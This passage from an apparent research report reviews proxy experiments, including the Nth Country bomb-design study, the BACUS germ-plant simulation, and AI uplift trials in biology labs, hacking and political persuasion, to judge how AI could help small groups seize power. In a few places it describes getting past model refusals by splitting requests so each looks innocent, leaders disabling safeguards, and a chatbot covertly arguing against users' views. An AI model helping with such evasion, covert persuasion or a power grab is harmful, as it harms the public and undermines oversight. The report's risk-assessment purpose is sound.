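Eby and Germain wrote that the laboratory's calculations differed from two of the team's numbers, and that the team's confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The Department of Energy still withholds the numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference was large. Decades later, Dobson told a journalist that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, had taken the two remaining physicists aside and said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". When they asked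 how impressive, Frank said it would have been on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Based on such interviews, Burr presented the experiment as a success in 2003. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, was not convinced. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) noted that nothing in the released text implied that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. He found Frank's remark nearly meaningless, since "the same order of magnitude" could cover very different explosions. He guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, well below Hiroshima, because he doubted that three new PhDs had the necessary mix of skills. He thought three more experienced physicists, with some engineering and chemistry between them, might have done better.

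Wellerstein also explained why a paper design is weak evidence. In his view, now that everyone knows bombs are possible, the hard part of designing one is having good reason to believe it will work. American and Soviet designers gained that confidence by correcting their equations against a long series of test explosions. The Livermore team had no tests of its own, so its belief in its design was weak evidence that the design would work until someone with better information checked it.

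The documents the National Security Archive published in January 2025 weaken part of this argument. They include a heavily censored report on the briefings Dobson and Selden gave to government agencies until the summer of 1968, in the style of a television news programme. Introducing the briefing, Frank told officials they could freely repeat two facts: the team had used only unclassified sources, and the experiment had succeeded. A State Department notice for one of these briefings likewise described the result as a workable design.

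There is now evidence from the time that someone besides the designers thought the bomb would work. It is weaker than the word of two separate witnesses, because Frank had helped to run the experiment and the official who wrote the notice had already attended a briefing. "Success" also doesn't specify the yield. A design could count as workable even if it fell well short of its designers' prediction, which would fit what Eby and Germain wrote. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) called the outcome undetermined. After the 2025 release, it seems more likely than not that the bomb would have exploded with considerable force, but how much force remains secret.

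### Could anyone build a bomb?

Popular retellings simplify the experiment. Amusing Planet's *The 1967 Experiment That Proved Anyone Can Design a Nuclear Weapon* (2023) does so in its title, although the article itself limits the claim to technically skilled people with the right resources. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Stober's account, *No Experience Necessary* (2003), with a summary that described the team as three post-docs "with no nuclear knowledge".

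That description is wrong. Dobson had written a thesis on radioactive decay and had taught himself a fair amount of nuclear physics. Selden had taken a one-semester course from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos, where the United States built its first atomic bombs. They lacked knowledge of weapons. At one of the briefings, somebody asked whether any three physicists could have done it, and Frank suggested that they could not. According to the record the National Security Archive released, he placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and stressed how strictly the laboratory selected its staff.

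The team could also use Livermore's library of unclassified reports, its computers and the time of its senior staff, all of which an ordinary trio would lack. Working inside a weapons laboratory risked exposing the physicists to hints, and they recorded every one they noticed, including a colleague's suggestive paperweight. They judged that they had learned nothing important this way, but admitted that they drew inferences from chance remarks only because they knew where they were working.

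Designing a bomb takes far less work than building one. Frank included an estimate that the plant to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people. If "several hundred" means 300, design and one year of production would take 303 person-years of work, only 3 of them for design. An AI system that tripled the speed of design would have an uplift ratio of 3 on the Nth Country task, but it would save only 2 of the 303 person-years, or less than 1%.

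Designing the bomb still matters, because 300 plant workers are no use to a government without a designer. If AI replaced a skill that the government could not hire at any price, it would matter far more than the hours suggest. But the government would still have to recruit, pay and trust the 300 workers. The argument that helpers can refuse applies mostly to these workers, and the experiment left them out.

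Wellerstein concluded that it is unwarranted, and perhaps misleading, to cite the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. In light of the new documents, "unwarranted" is a little too strong, since three very able physicists probably did design one. His other objections hold whatever the yield was. Designing a bomb is different from building one, and the rules concerned a state that wanted a military arsenal, not terrorists. Terrorists could be satisfied with a much weaker explosion and would have little reason to attempt such a complicated device. Selden himself thought a terrorist group could do it only if it had great technical skill and a lot of resources.

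The physicists apparently succeeded unaided, so an AI trial that repeated the exercise with similar people and enough time could be too easy to show any uplift. It would have to use less qualified people or a tighter deadline, and would then measure whether AI reduces the skill or time the work requires.

### A germ factory in a barber shop

Thirty years later, another part of the US government went beyond work on paper. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether a small group could secretly set up a plant for making anthrax, and what might reveal it. The project was called BACUS, short for Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures. A signature here is any outward trace of an activity, such as a telling purchase, a smell or a source of heat.

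*Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* (Lowy, 2001) gives an unusually full account, though the team never made anthrax, despite the headline. The microbiologists and engineers on the team had the kind of experience found in the pharmaceutical or pesticide industry, and none were germ warfare experts. They bought their equipment from ordinary shops and suppliers and installed it in a disused recreation hall and barber shop at the Nevada Test Site, where the United States used to test nuclear weapons. Within weeks they were growing substantial quantities of harmless relatives of the anthrax bacterium, one of them common in pesticides. They did this twice, in late 1999 and summer 2000, to see whether the season affected the traces.

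Lowy and AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* both give the cost as $1.6 million. *Nevada Test Site*, a page by the military information service GlobalSecurity, gives roughly $1 million, and *The Tyranny of Experts*, a dissertation on biological weapons programmes (Nordmann, 2008), gives $1.8 million. None of these accounts separates wages from equipment, so the figures may cover different things, but all of them are very small for a weapons programme.

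The unknown size of the team is a more serious gap. When AlterNet asked how many people had worked there, the agency's spokeswoman, Major Linda Ritchie, could not answer. "A small group" might mean five people or thirty. That number matters more than the price for judging how small a covert operation can be, because each person involved might leak secrets or refuse orders.

Ritchie said that someone like her, with no technical background, would have found the work difficult, so in this case too the agency's own account rules out the idea that anyone could do it.

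The team did not turn the bacteria into the form that a weapons programme would use, or develop a way to spread them over a large area, although the project is sometimes described as the whole process carried out with a safe material. Jay Davis, who had headed the agency, told Lowy that officials stopped there to avoid violating the treaty that bans biological weapons. In the same interview, he estimated that terrorists could use such a plant to make enough anthrax to kill perhaps 10,000 people in a large city. BACUS had tested production, but the death toll depends on how well the germs spread, which Davis called "the real question" and the project did not test.

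The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, points to the failures of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make and use biological weapons. It argues that imagined attack scenarios routinely ignore the organizational and technical difficulties such groups face. BACUS was more realistic than an imagined scenario because its team bought and ran the equipment. But its members worked for the government, so they did not have to find recruits willing to commit mass murder or worry that one might talk to the police.

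### What is known about detection

BACUS could have shown whether a secret plant can be detected, a question the Nth Country Experiment did not address. The agency placed sensors in and around the area, and according to Lowy the project also looked at purchases, much as police do when they search for illegal drug laboratories. Lowy reports that the plant had no significant signature, but the person she quotes for this is Craig Smith, a bioterrorism expert at a medical society. Ritchie told AlterNet that the results were classified and would not say whether there had been any signatures. There is therefore little public evidence that the plant was undetectable.

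It is unclear which traces mattered to the agency. Nordmann notes that the book *Germs*, by the journalist Judith Miller and two colleagues, first describes the project as a search for suspicious purchases. He finds this unlikely, since nobody needs to buy equipment to learn how to order it, and he thinks the agency mainly wanted to study emissions from the building. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), the Pentagon's spokeswoman said only that the project had tested signatures with commercially available equipment and organisms. If the project mainly tested sensors, a null result would not show that a wary supplier would have failed to report a strange order.

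The setting biased the test in both directions. According to *Nevada Test Site*, the agency chose the building because it stood inside a guarded perimeter. The perimeter kept away neighbours, landlords and delivery drivers who might have noticed something odd in a town, so the plant seemed easier to hide than it would have been there. But whoever placed the sensors already knew where the plant was, whereas real investigators would have had to find it first, so the trial also made hiding seem harder than it would be.

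A fairer test would have investigators search a whole district containing several innocent laboratories and pick out the imitation weapons plant. They could then make the mistake of missing the plant or of accusing a vaccine maker. This illustrative test addresses a problem Nordmann raises about satellites and other distant observation. An analyst might see that a building is a biological laboratory but not what its owners intend. A database of citizens poses the same problem, since it looks much the same from outside whether a health service or a secret police force runs it.

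### Stopping early or replacing the ingredient

| | Nth Country Experiment | Project BACUS |
|---|---|---|
| Work carried out | A complete design on paper | Purchase of equipment and production of bacteria |
| Kept from the real activity | Reliance on open sources; doubt about whether the design would work | Real suppliers, real machines, real production problems |
| Replaced or left out | Nuclear material, manufacture, test explosion | Dangerous germ, final preparation, release |
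| Help from the sponsor | Library, computing, expert committee | Money, guarded site, official permission |
| Missing opposition | Foreign spies, inspectors, sabotage | Hostile police, suspicious neighbours, informers |

Stopping early works well when experts can judge the unfinished product and the remaining steps are not the main obstacle. The Livermore experiment did not meet the second condition, because Burr and many others regard access to nuclear material as the greatest barrier to a bomb. Researchers learn more about execution by replacing the dangerous ingredient, since machines break and deliveries arrive late with either version. This works only if the substitute behaves like the original and is no easier to get. The bacteria used for BACUS in Nevada grew much as anthrax would, but the experiment made a small group look more capable than it would be, because the team did not have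 to obtain a deadly strain or work in fear of infection.

Neither method guarantees a harmless result. Under US law, the Livermore design was secret from the moment the physicists wrote it down, even though they had used only public sources, and the government still withholds most of it. No comparable law would keep an excellent coup plan secret. The experience of running the plant would have been just as useful for making anthrax, and it can't be thrown away as a bacterium can.

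Both methods have a counterpart in research on power grabs. A team could plan an operation in full and stop before anyone acts on it. Or it could do the work on people who have agreed to it, for example by compiling files on 200 volunteers instead of 200 dissidents. The searching and filing would hardly change. But people, unlike bacteria, behave differently depending on the purpose of the work. A clerk who would never hand over a dissident's address might happily help with a volunteer's, and no team member would have a reason to leak the plan.

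The harmless volunteer version would remove the risk of refusal and betrayal, which would inflate the results of a large organization more than those of a small team. Suppose each participant in a real operation had an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The probability of keeping the secret would be 0.99⁵, or about 95%, for five people and 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, for two hundred. In that version both groups would keep it almost every time, so the experiment would understate what a leader gains by replacing helpers with AI.

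The people chosen to imitate an adversary can also skew the result. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), warns of "mirror-imaging", the belief that an opponent would approach a technical problem as the analyst does. He was criticizing studies of hypothetical new germs, but the same thing can happen in an actual trial, as it did when the physicists at Livermore picked the bomb that interested them. Recruiting several teams with different backgrounds would at least show how much the result depends on who is on the team.

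Tucker also objected to the secrecy. The United States had left BACUS and two related projects out of its annual declarations under the biological weapons treaty, and he thought it would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same. Outsiders can't see the motive for a secret rehearsal, so they have to judge it by the capability it creates. The concern would be greater if the rehearsal were for a power grab, because a government that secretly trained a small AI-assisted team to compile files on volunteers would then have a team that could compile them on anyone.

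## Laboratory and hacking trials

Since 2025, several research groups have compared people who have AI with people who don't, in biology laboratories and on practice computer systems. These trials replace the dangerous part with something harmless, as the germ factory in Nevada did, but unlike the factory they measure uplift. Their results vary greatly with the proxy.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The groups were too small to rule out luck, and staff helped people who got stuck.

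The pilot's more lasting contribution is a list of requirements for a good proxy task. Above all, the task must be safe even when a beginner makes mistakes. It should also be so hard that almost nobody succeeds without AI, and it should represent what an offender in a stated scenario would do. Participants should be able to attempt later stages after failing earlier ones, and scores should be based on instrument readings wherever possible. A much larger trial revealed a drawback to making the task so hard.

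### Building a harmless virus

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial in which Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI could help a novice build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

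Three of the proxy's five tasks formed the core of the virus-making workflow: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and getting cells to produce virus particles. The virus was harmless and couldn't reproduce on its own. Active Site notes that it is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, so using it also made the work easier.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method and pick materials from an inventory that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

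| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row became the headline result, but it rests on only nine people who finished, four with AI and five without. Two more finishers in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers can learn little about the effect of AI from a task that almost nobody can do with or without it.

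The intermediate steps were more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model to the combined data from all five tasks. Their best estimate was that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or doubled it. They chose this analysis because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the test they had registered in advance. They conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion but brought a modest benefit,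 and that benchmarks taken on a computer may overstate how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory.

The trial also bears on how to combine results from separate functions. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so finishing the core tasks meant producing the virus and assembling the DNA. In the internet group, 12% produced the virus and 18% assembled the DNA. If the two successes were unrelated, about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% did. In the AI group, the expected rate was 3% and the actual rate was 5.2%. A few able people succeeded at most things they tried. Multiplying success rates across functions as if they were independent could therefore make a power grab look harder than it would be for a capable team.

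### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%.

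Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a future result would mean for the real danger. If a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25% finishing with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would roughly double their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.7%. A panel of coup historians could similarly estimate what uplift on a power-grab proxy would mean for the real risk, though their estimate would still be a matter of opinion.

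### The same models on a different proxy

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices with models of the same generation, and in several cases the same models. The 57 participants worked entirely on computers, answering hard biology questions or solving programming problems from eight sets of tasks. The longest took up to 13 hours. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

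That number is an odds ratio, so it isn't directly comparable with Active Site's 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, an uplift ratio of about 3.5. The gap between the two studies is still large, and the AI models can't explain much of it.

The proxies can help explain why the results of Zhang and colleagues and Active Site contradict each other. In a quiz, the AI can produce the answer for the participant to submit, while in a laboratory somebody still has to handle the cells. The models often scored higher on the quizzes alone than the novices using them did. Scoring also explains part of the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many questions, while Active Site's headline result counted only people who succeeded at all three hard tasks. On single tasks, the AI group was usually ahead in the laboratory as well.

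The materials that experimenters give participants can also affect measured uplift. On one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, novices with AI scored 0.53 and novices without it scored 0.58, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone had received the research paper on which the problem was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the paper, the step where AI would have helped most, although faulty instructions and some refusals also affected this set. An intelligence-gathering proxy that supplied an organized folder of documents could hide uplift in the same way.

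*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two studies and suggests uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. For a power grab, this would suggest high uplift in planning and administration and low uplift in enforcement.

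But a later analysis of Active Site's records shows that planning and lab work are harder to separate. The analysis, presented in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), was done by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, whose researchers read participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) then succeeded, which suggested that poor lab technique was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that in their last attempt, only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 12 out of 29, or 41%.

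Many participants had therefore failed at a step that involves only reading and choosing, and the AI had often given them bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but in November 2026 they still described such a trial as a future one. The 5.2% and 6.6% come from a trial of mid-2025 AI, so they don't establish a limit on what AI can do for a novice now.

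### Plans that nobody carries out

Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights kept the harmful goal but limited the task to work on paper, as in the experiment with the Livermore physicists. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks by fictional offenders. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with AI help.

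Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count an improvement only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used AI to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise a plan they had written without AI. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the specialists judged that 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on which of the four domains they covered, contained expert-level instruction. An AI system can evidently give expert-sounding instruction without making the user's plan much better than a search engine would.

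In the revision test, people wrote their first plan on one day and revised it with AI on another, but nobody revised a plan without AI. The extra day of work could by itself have improved the plans. This flaw alone could not produce a positive result, because Gupta and colleagues also required uplift in plans written from scratch.

They regard the fact that no plan was carried out as the most basic limitation, since the specialists could only predict whether a plan would work. A trial of coup plans would depend even more on such predictions. Unlike the laboratory trials, the study does measure secrecy, because its graders estimated how likely security forces were to stop each plot, but these estimates are also only expert guesses.

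### Practice networks without defenders

Hacking trials can use a more complete proxy, because breaking into a computer set up for the purpose takes much the same steps as breaking into somebody else's. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, commissioned such a trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems and software flaws, and formed three complete attacks of increasing difficulty.

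Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant across the attacks. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Comparing only finishers can also understate AI's benefit, because if AI helps some weaker participants finish slowly, they lower the AI group's average speed.

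AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skill and motivation to keep going. Active Site's participants also got further with AI but weren't much more likely to finish. In both trials, counting only completed operations would have missed most of AI's benefit to beginners.

The result was soon out of date. RAND published the human trial on May 28 and a follow-up on June 25. In the follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out work on a computer instead of just advising the user. With models available in April 2026 and simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20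 in total. A person had to step in only when a process froze.

The follow-up is the AI-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. It had no groups of participants to compare, so it is not an uplift trial, but it changes the conclusion here. The 2025 trial measured how well people could use a chatbot's advice, but by 2026 a person no longer needed to understand the advice on this proxy. Researchers should expect the same for any power-grab proxy that people can complete entirely on a computer.

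The practice systems had no opponent watching them, closing holes or throwing the intruder out. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and they note that defenders may gain from AI too. A coup proxy without an opponent would have the same flaw and would probably make AI look more useful than it is, because a plan that works against a passive target may fail when somebody reacts to it.

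### Refusals and safeguards

Developers train AI models to decline dangerous requests, and many also use separate filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous exchanges. A lawful proxy task may trigger neither refusals nor filters. For example, a model has no reason to refuse to plan deliveries for a relief agency, but the refusals in *PowerBench* suggest it might refuse to plan them for a coup. If a proxy removes these refusals, the experiment overstates how useful AI would be to a plotter with an ordinary account.

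Active Site's participants used models without the classifiers, so the trial measured what the AI could do rather than what a member of the public would have obtained from it. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those (one in five of all AI users) needed three or more follow-up messages. The modest uplift in the RAND trial therefore partly reflects the safeguards.

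Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of their AI users gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The figure can't support so strong a claim, because it comes from an analysis of what participants wrote and counts someone who never met a refusal the same as someone who got around one. Exam-style biology questions may have been too innocuous to trigger the safeguards. The study does show that these safeguards rarely hindered participants on this proxy task.

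Gupta and colleagues separated the two questions best. They tested a model before release and found material uplift in the radiological domain. The developers then changed its training and content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second test. The first test measured capability, and the second came closer to measuring what a customer could get.

Whether trials with or without safeguards are more relevant to a power grab depends on the plotter. Someone with a public account is subject to the safeguards. The head of an AI company may be able to switch them off, and a government might obtain a version without them. Forethought considers such people the most likely to attempt a coup, and a trial without safeguards is more realistic for them. A plotter could also divide the work so that each request looks innocent, such as a request to process payroll for a disloyal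 regiment.

An experimenter could measure refusals separately, without human participants, by sending a model the same request with a lawful purpose and with an illegitimate one. Suppose AI has an uplift ratio of 3 on a lawful task and refuses 40% of requests when the purpose is illegitimate. If people whose requests fail go back to their ordinary tools, the average ratio is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If they can rephrase the request and get help, the average is closer to 3.

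### Novices or experts?

Most of these trials tested beginners, and critics think that is the wrong group. Past attackers often had training. Experts also know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. They may therefore be able to do dangerous things with AI well before beginners can, in which case trials of beginners would give warning too late.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one adult in a million wants to kill large numbers of people. A country with 50 million adults has 50 such people, but the expected number among its 100,000 trained biologists is 0.1. A small chance of success for each novice could then matter more than a large chance for each expert. The reply assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want this, and that a novice's attack would do as much damage as an expert's.

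Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on long laboratory experience at SecureBio and write that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. They warn biosecurity professionals against relying on people's lack of practice to prevent misuse. If they are right, novices are worth testing even if an individual expert is more dangerous than an individual novice.

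The evidence on who gains more from AI is mixed. In the RAND trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, but a hacking competition gave the opposite result. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day contest in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. The contest wasn't a randomized trial, so teams that used AI may have differed from the others in other ways. The results may also differ because the RAND participants had chatbots, which may suit beginners better than agents that need supervision.

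Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, discusses its limits in a commentary for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. He accepts that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define for inventing something new than for following an established method.

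The case for testing novices is stronger for power grabs than for biology. A leader who plans a coup can often find skilled people, but can't be sure they will cooperate. Relatives, old comrades and party loyalists are safer, but few of them know how to run a logistics network or a surveillance database. If AI makes loyal amateurs good enough at this work, the leader can choose helpers for loyalty alone. A trial with novices measures whether AI can do this. Experts would still be the right subjects for testing whether AI lets one experienced planner do the work of a whole staff.

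### Participants who work alone

To simulate a person working without helpers, Active Site blocked email, messaging and posting on forums. Los Alamos kept its participants apart. These were sensible choices for a trial about lone offenders, but they make the results hard to apply to organizations, where someone who gets stuck can ask a colleague. If AI partly substitutes for that colleague, a trial that forbids such help overstates how useful AI would be to a member of a team.

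The error can also go the other way. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) starts from tasks that need several specialists, such as a domain expert and a programmer. AI can change how much another person adds, apart from any change in what each can do alone. If AI supplies passable programming, the expert may finish a project without the programmer. That loss of one of two jobs is the result that matters for the argument about helpers, but a trial that tested the expert only on questions in the expert's own field could miss it and find no uplift.

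The paper assumes that access to AI never reduces what a person can do. The weaker Hack The Box teams cast doubt on whether this always holds for performance, since people can waste time on bad advice or lose track of what an agent is doing.

The trials also leave out much of the work that forces an operation to involve other people. Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, whereas the team in Project BACUS had at least bought its own equipment. Participants didn't have to recruit or pay anyone, or worry that a colleague would reveal what they were doing. Hack The Box studied teams, but it compared them with other competing teams rather than with a large organization, so its results can't show how many people AI would replace.

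Testing teams instead of individuals would be expensive. According to Righetti, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Its 153 participants would make only 30 teams of five, or 15 per group. If 3 of the 15 teams without AI succeeded and 8 of the 15 with AI did, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold, because chance alone would produce one at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Scoring each team on the steps it completes would give more information about so few teams, as it did for Active Site's individual participants.

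## Election campaigns

A national election campaign recruits tens of thousands of people within months and works to a fixed deadline against a determined opponent. The laboratory and hacking trials had no opponent and little or no recruitment, so campaigns could cover what those trials left out. Researchers have also run field experiments on campaign persuasion for decades, and they recently tested AI against professional persuaders.

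### The campaign as an organization

Just before the 2024 US presidential election, Kamala Harris's campaign had 2,505 staff and 358 offices across the battleground states, according to The Washington Times (2024). West Hawaii Today's *The ground game* reports that the campaign counted 63,000 volunteer shifts, more than 600,000 doors knocked and more than 3 million calls in one week that October. CBS News reports more than 124,000 shifts for the week of October 14 to 21. Assuming three-hour shifts, volunteers would have worked 372,000 hours that week, equivalent to 9,300 full-time workers and almost four times the hours of the paid staff.

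Harris's campaign said that 360,000 volunteers signed up in her first week as a candidate and that donors gave $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hold the ‘blue wall,’ or light up the Sun Belt?* (2024). A Republican spokesperson told 10News that the party had over 300 offices, hundreds of paid staff and more than 27,000 trained volunteer captains (*Harris, Trump build up ground game as Election Day nears*, 2024).

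Most of this work fits the seven functions.

| Part of the campaign | Example of its work | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Data and polling staff | Finding supporters who often fail to vote | Intelligence gathering |
| Strategists | Choosing a message and the states to fight for | Planning |
| Organizers and canvassers | Winning over voters and signing up volunteers | Persuasion and recruitment |
| Field offices | Getting canvassers and leaflets to the right streets | Logistics |
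| Fundraisers, accountants and lawyers | Raising money, paying staff, reporting donations | Money and administration |
| Senior staff | Keeping private polls from the opponent | Secrecy (slight) |
| Nobody | None | Enforcement |

Legal compliance is administrative work, but its purpose is openness, and plotters don't publish their accounts. Because candidates must disclose their spending, the Washington Post could count 39 congressional candidates who had paid for an OpenAI subscription, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026).

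Campaigns also need a few people for their public standing. Ballotpedia's *Kamala Harris presidential campaign staff, 2024* explains that candidates often name elected officials and other important figures in their party's coalition as campaign chairs. A plotter courts a respected general for the same reason. AI could draft the general's statement of support, but it can't replace the general's standing.

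### AI against professional persuaders

The best evidence on whether AI can replace persuaders comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell people which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

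The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
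| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

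In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

These experiments compare AI working alone with people working alone, so they measure replacement rather than uplift, which suits the argument about helpers. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that powerful actors could use AI instead of the professional persuaders they employ in text campaigns. The result doesn't extend to knocking on the 600,000 doors, because nobody has run the same comparison face to face.

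AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign that starts early would therefore lose most of what it gained, but the fading would hardly matter to a plotter who needs a battalion commander to stay in barracks for one night.

Other experiments have also found that AI conversations can be more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an earlier study in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards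 Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of a political advertisement.

### Getting people to listen

People in all of these experiments had agreed to take part, but a campaign has to find an audience first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured acceptance among people who had already received the message.

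*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

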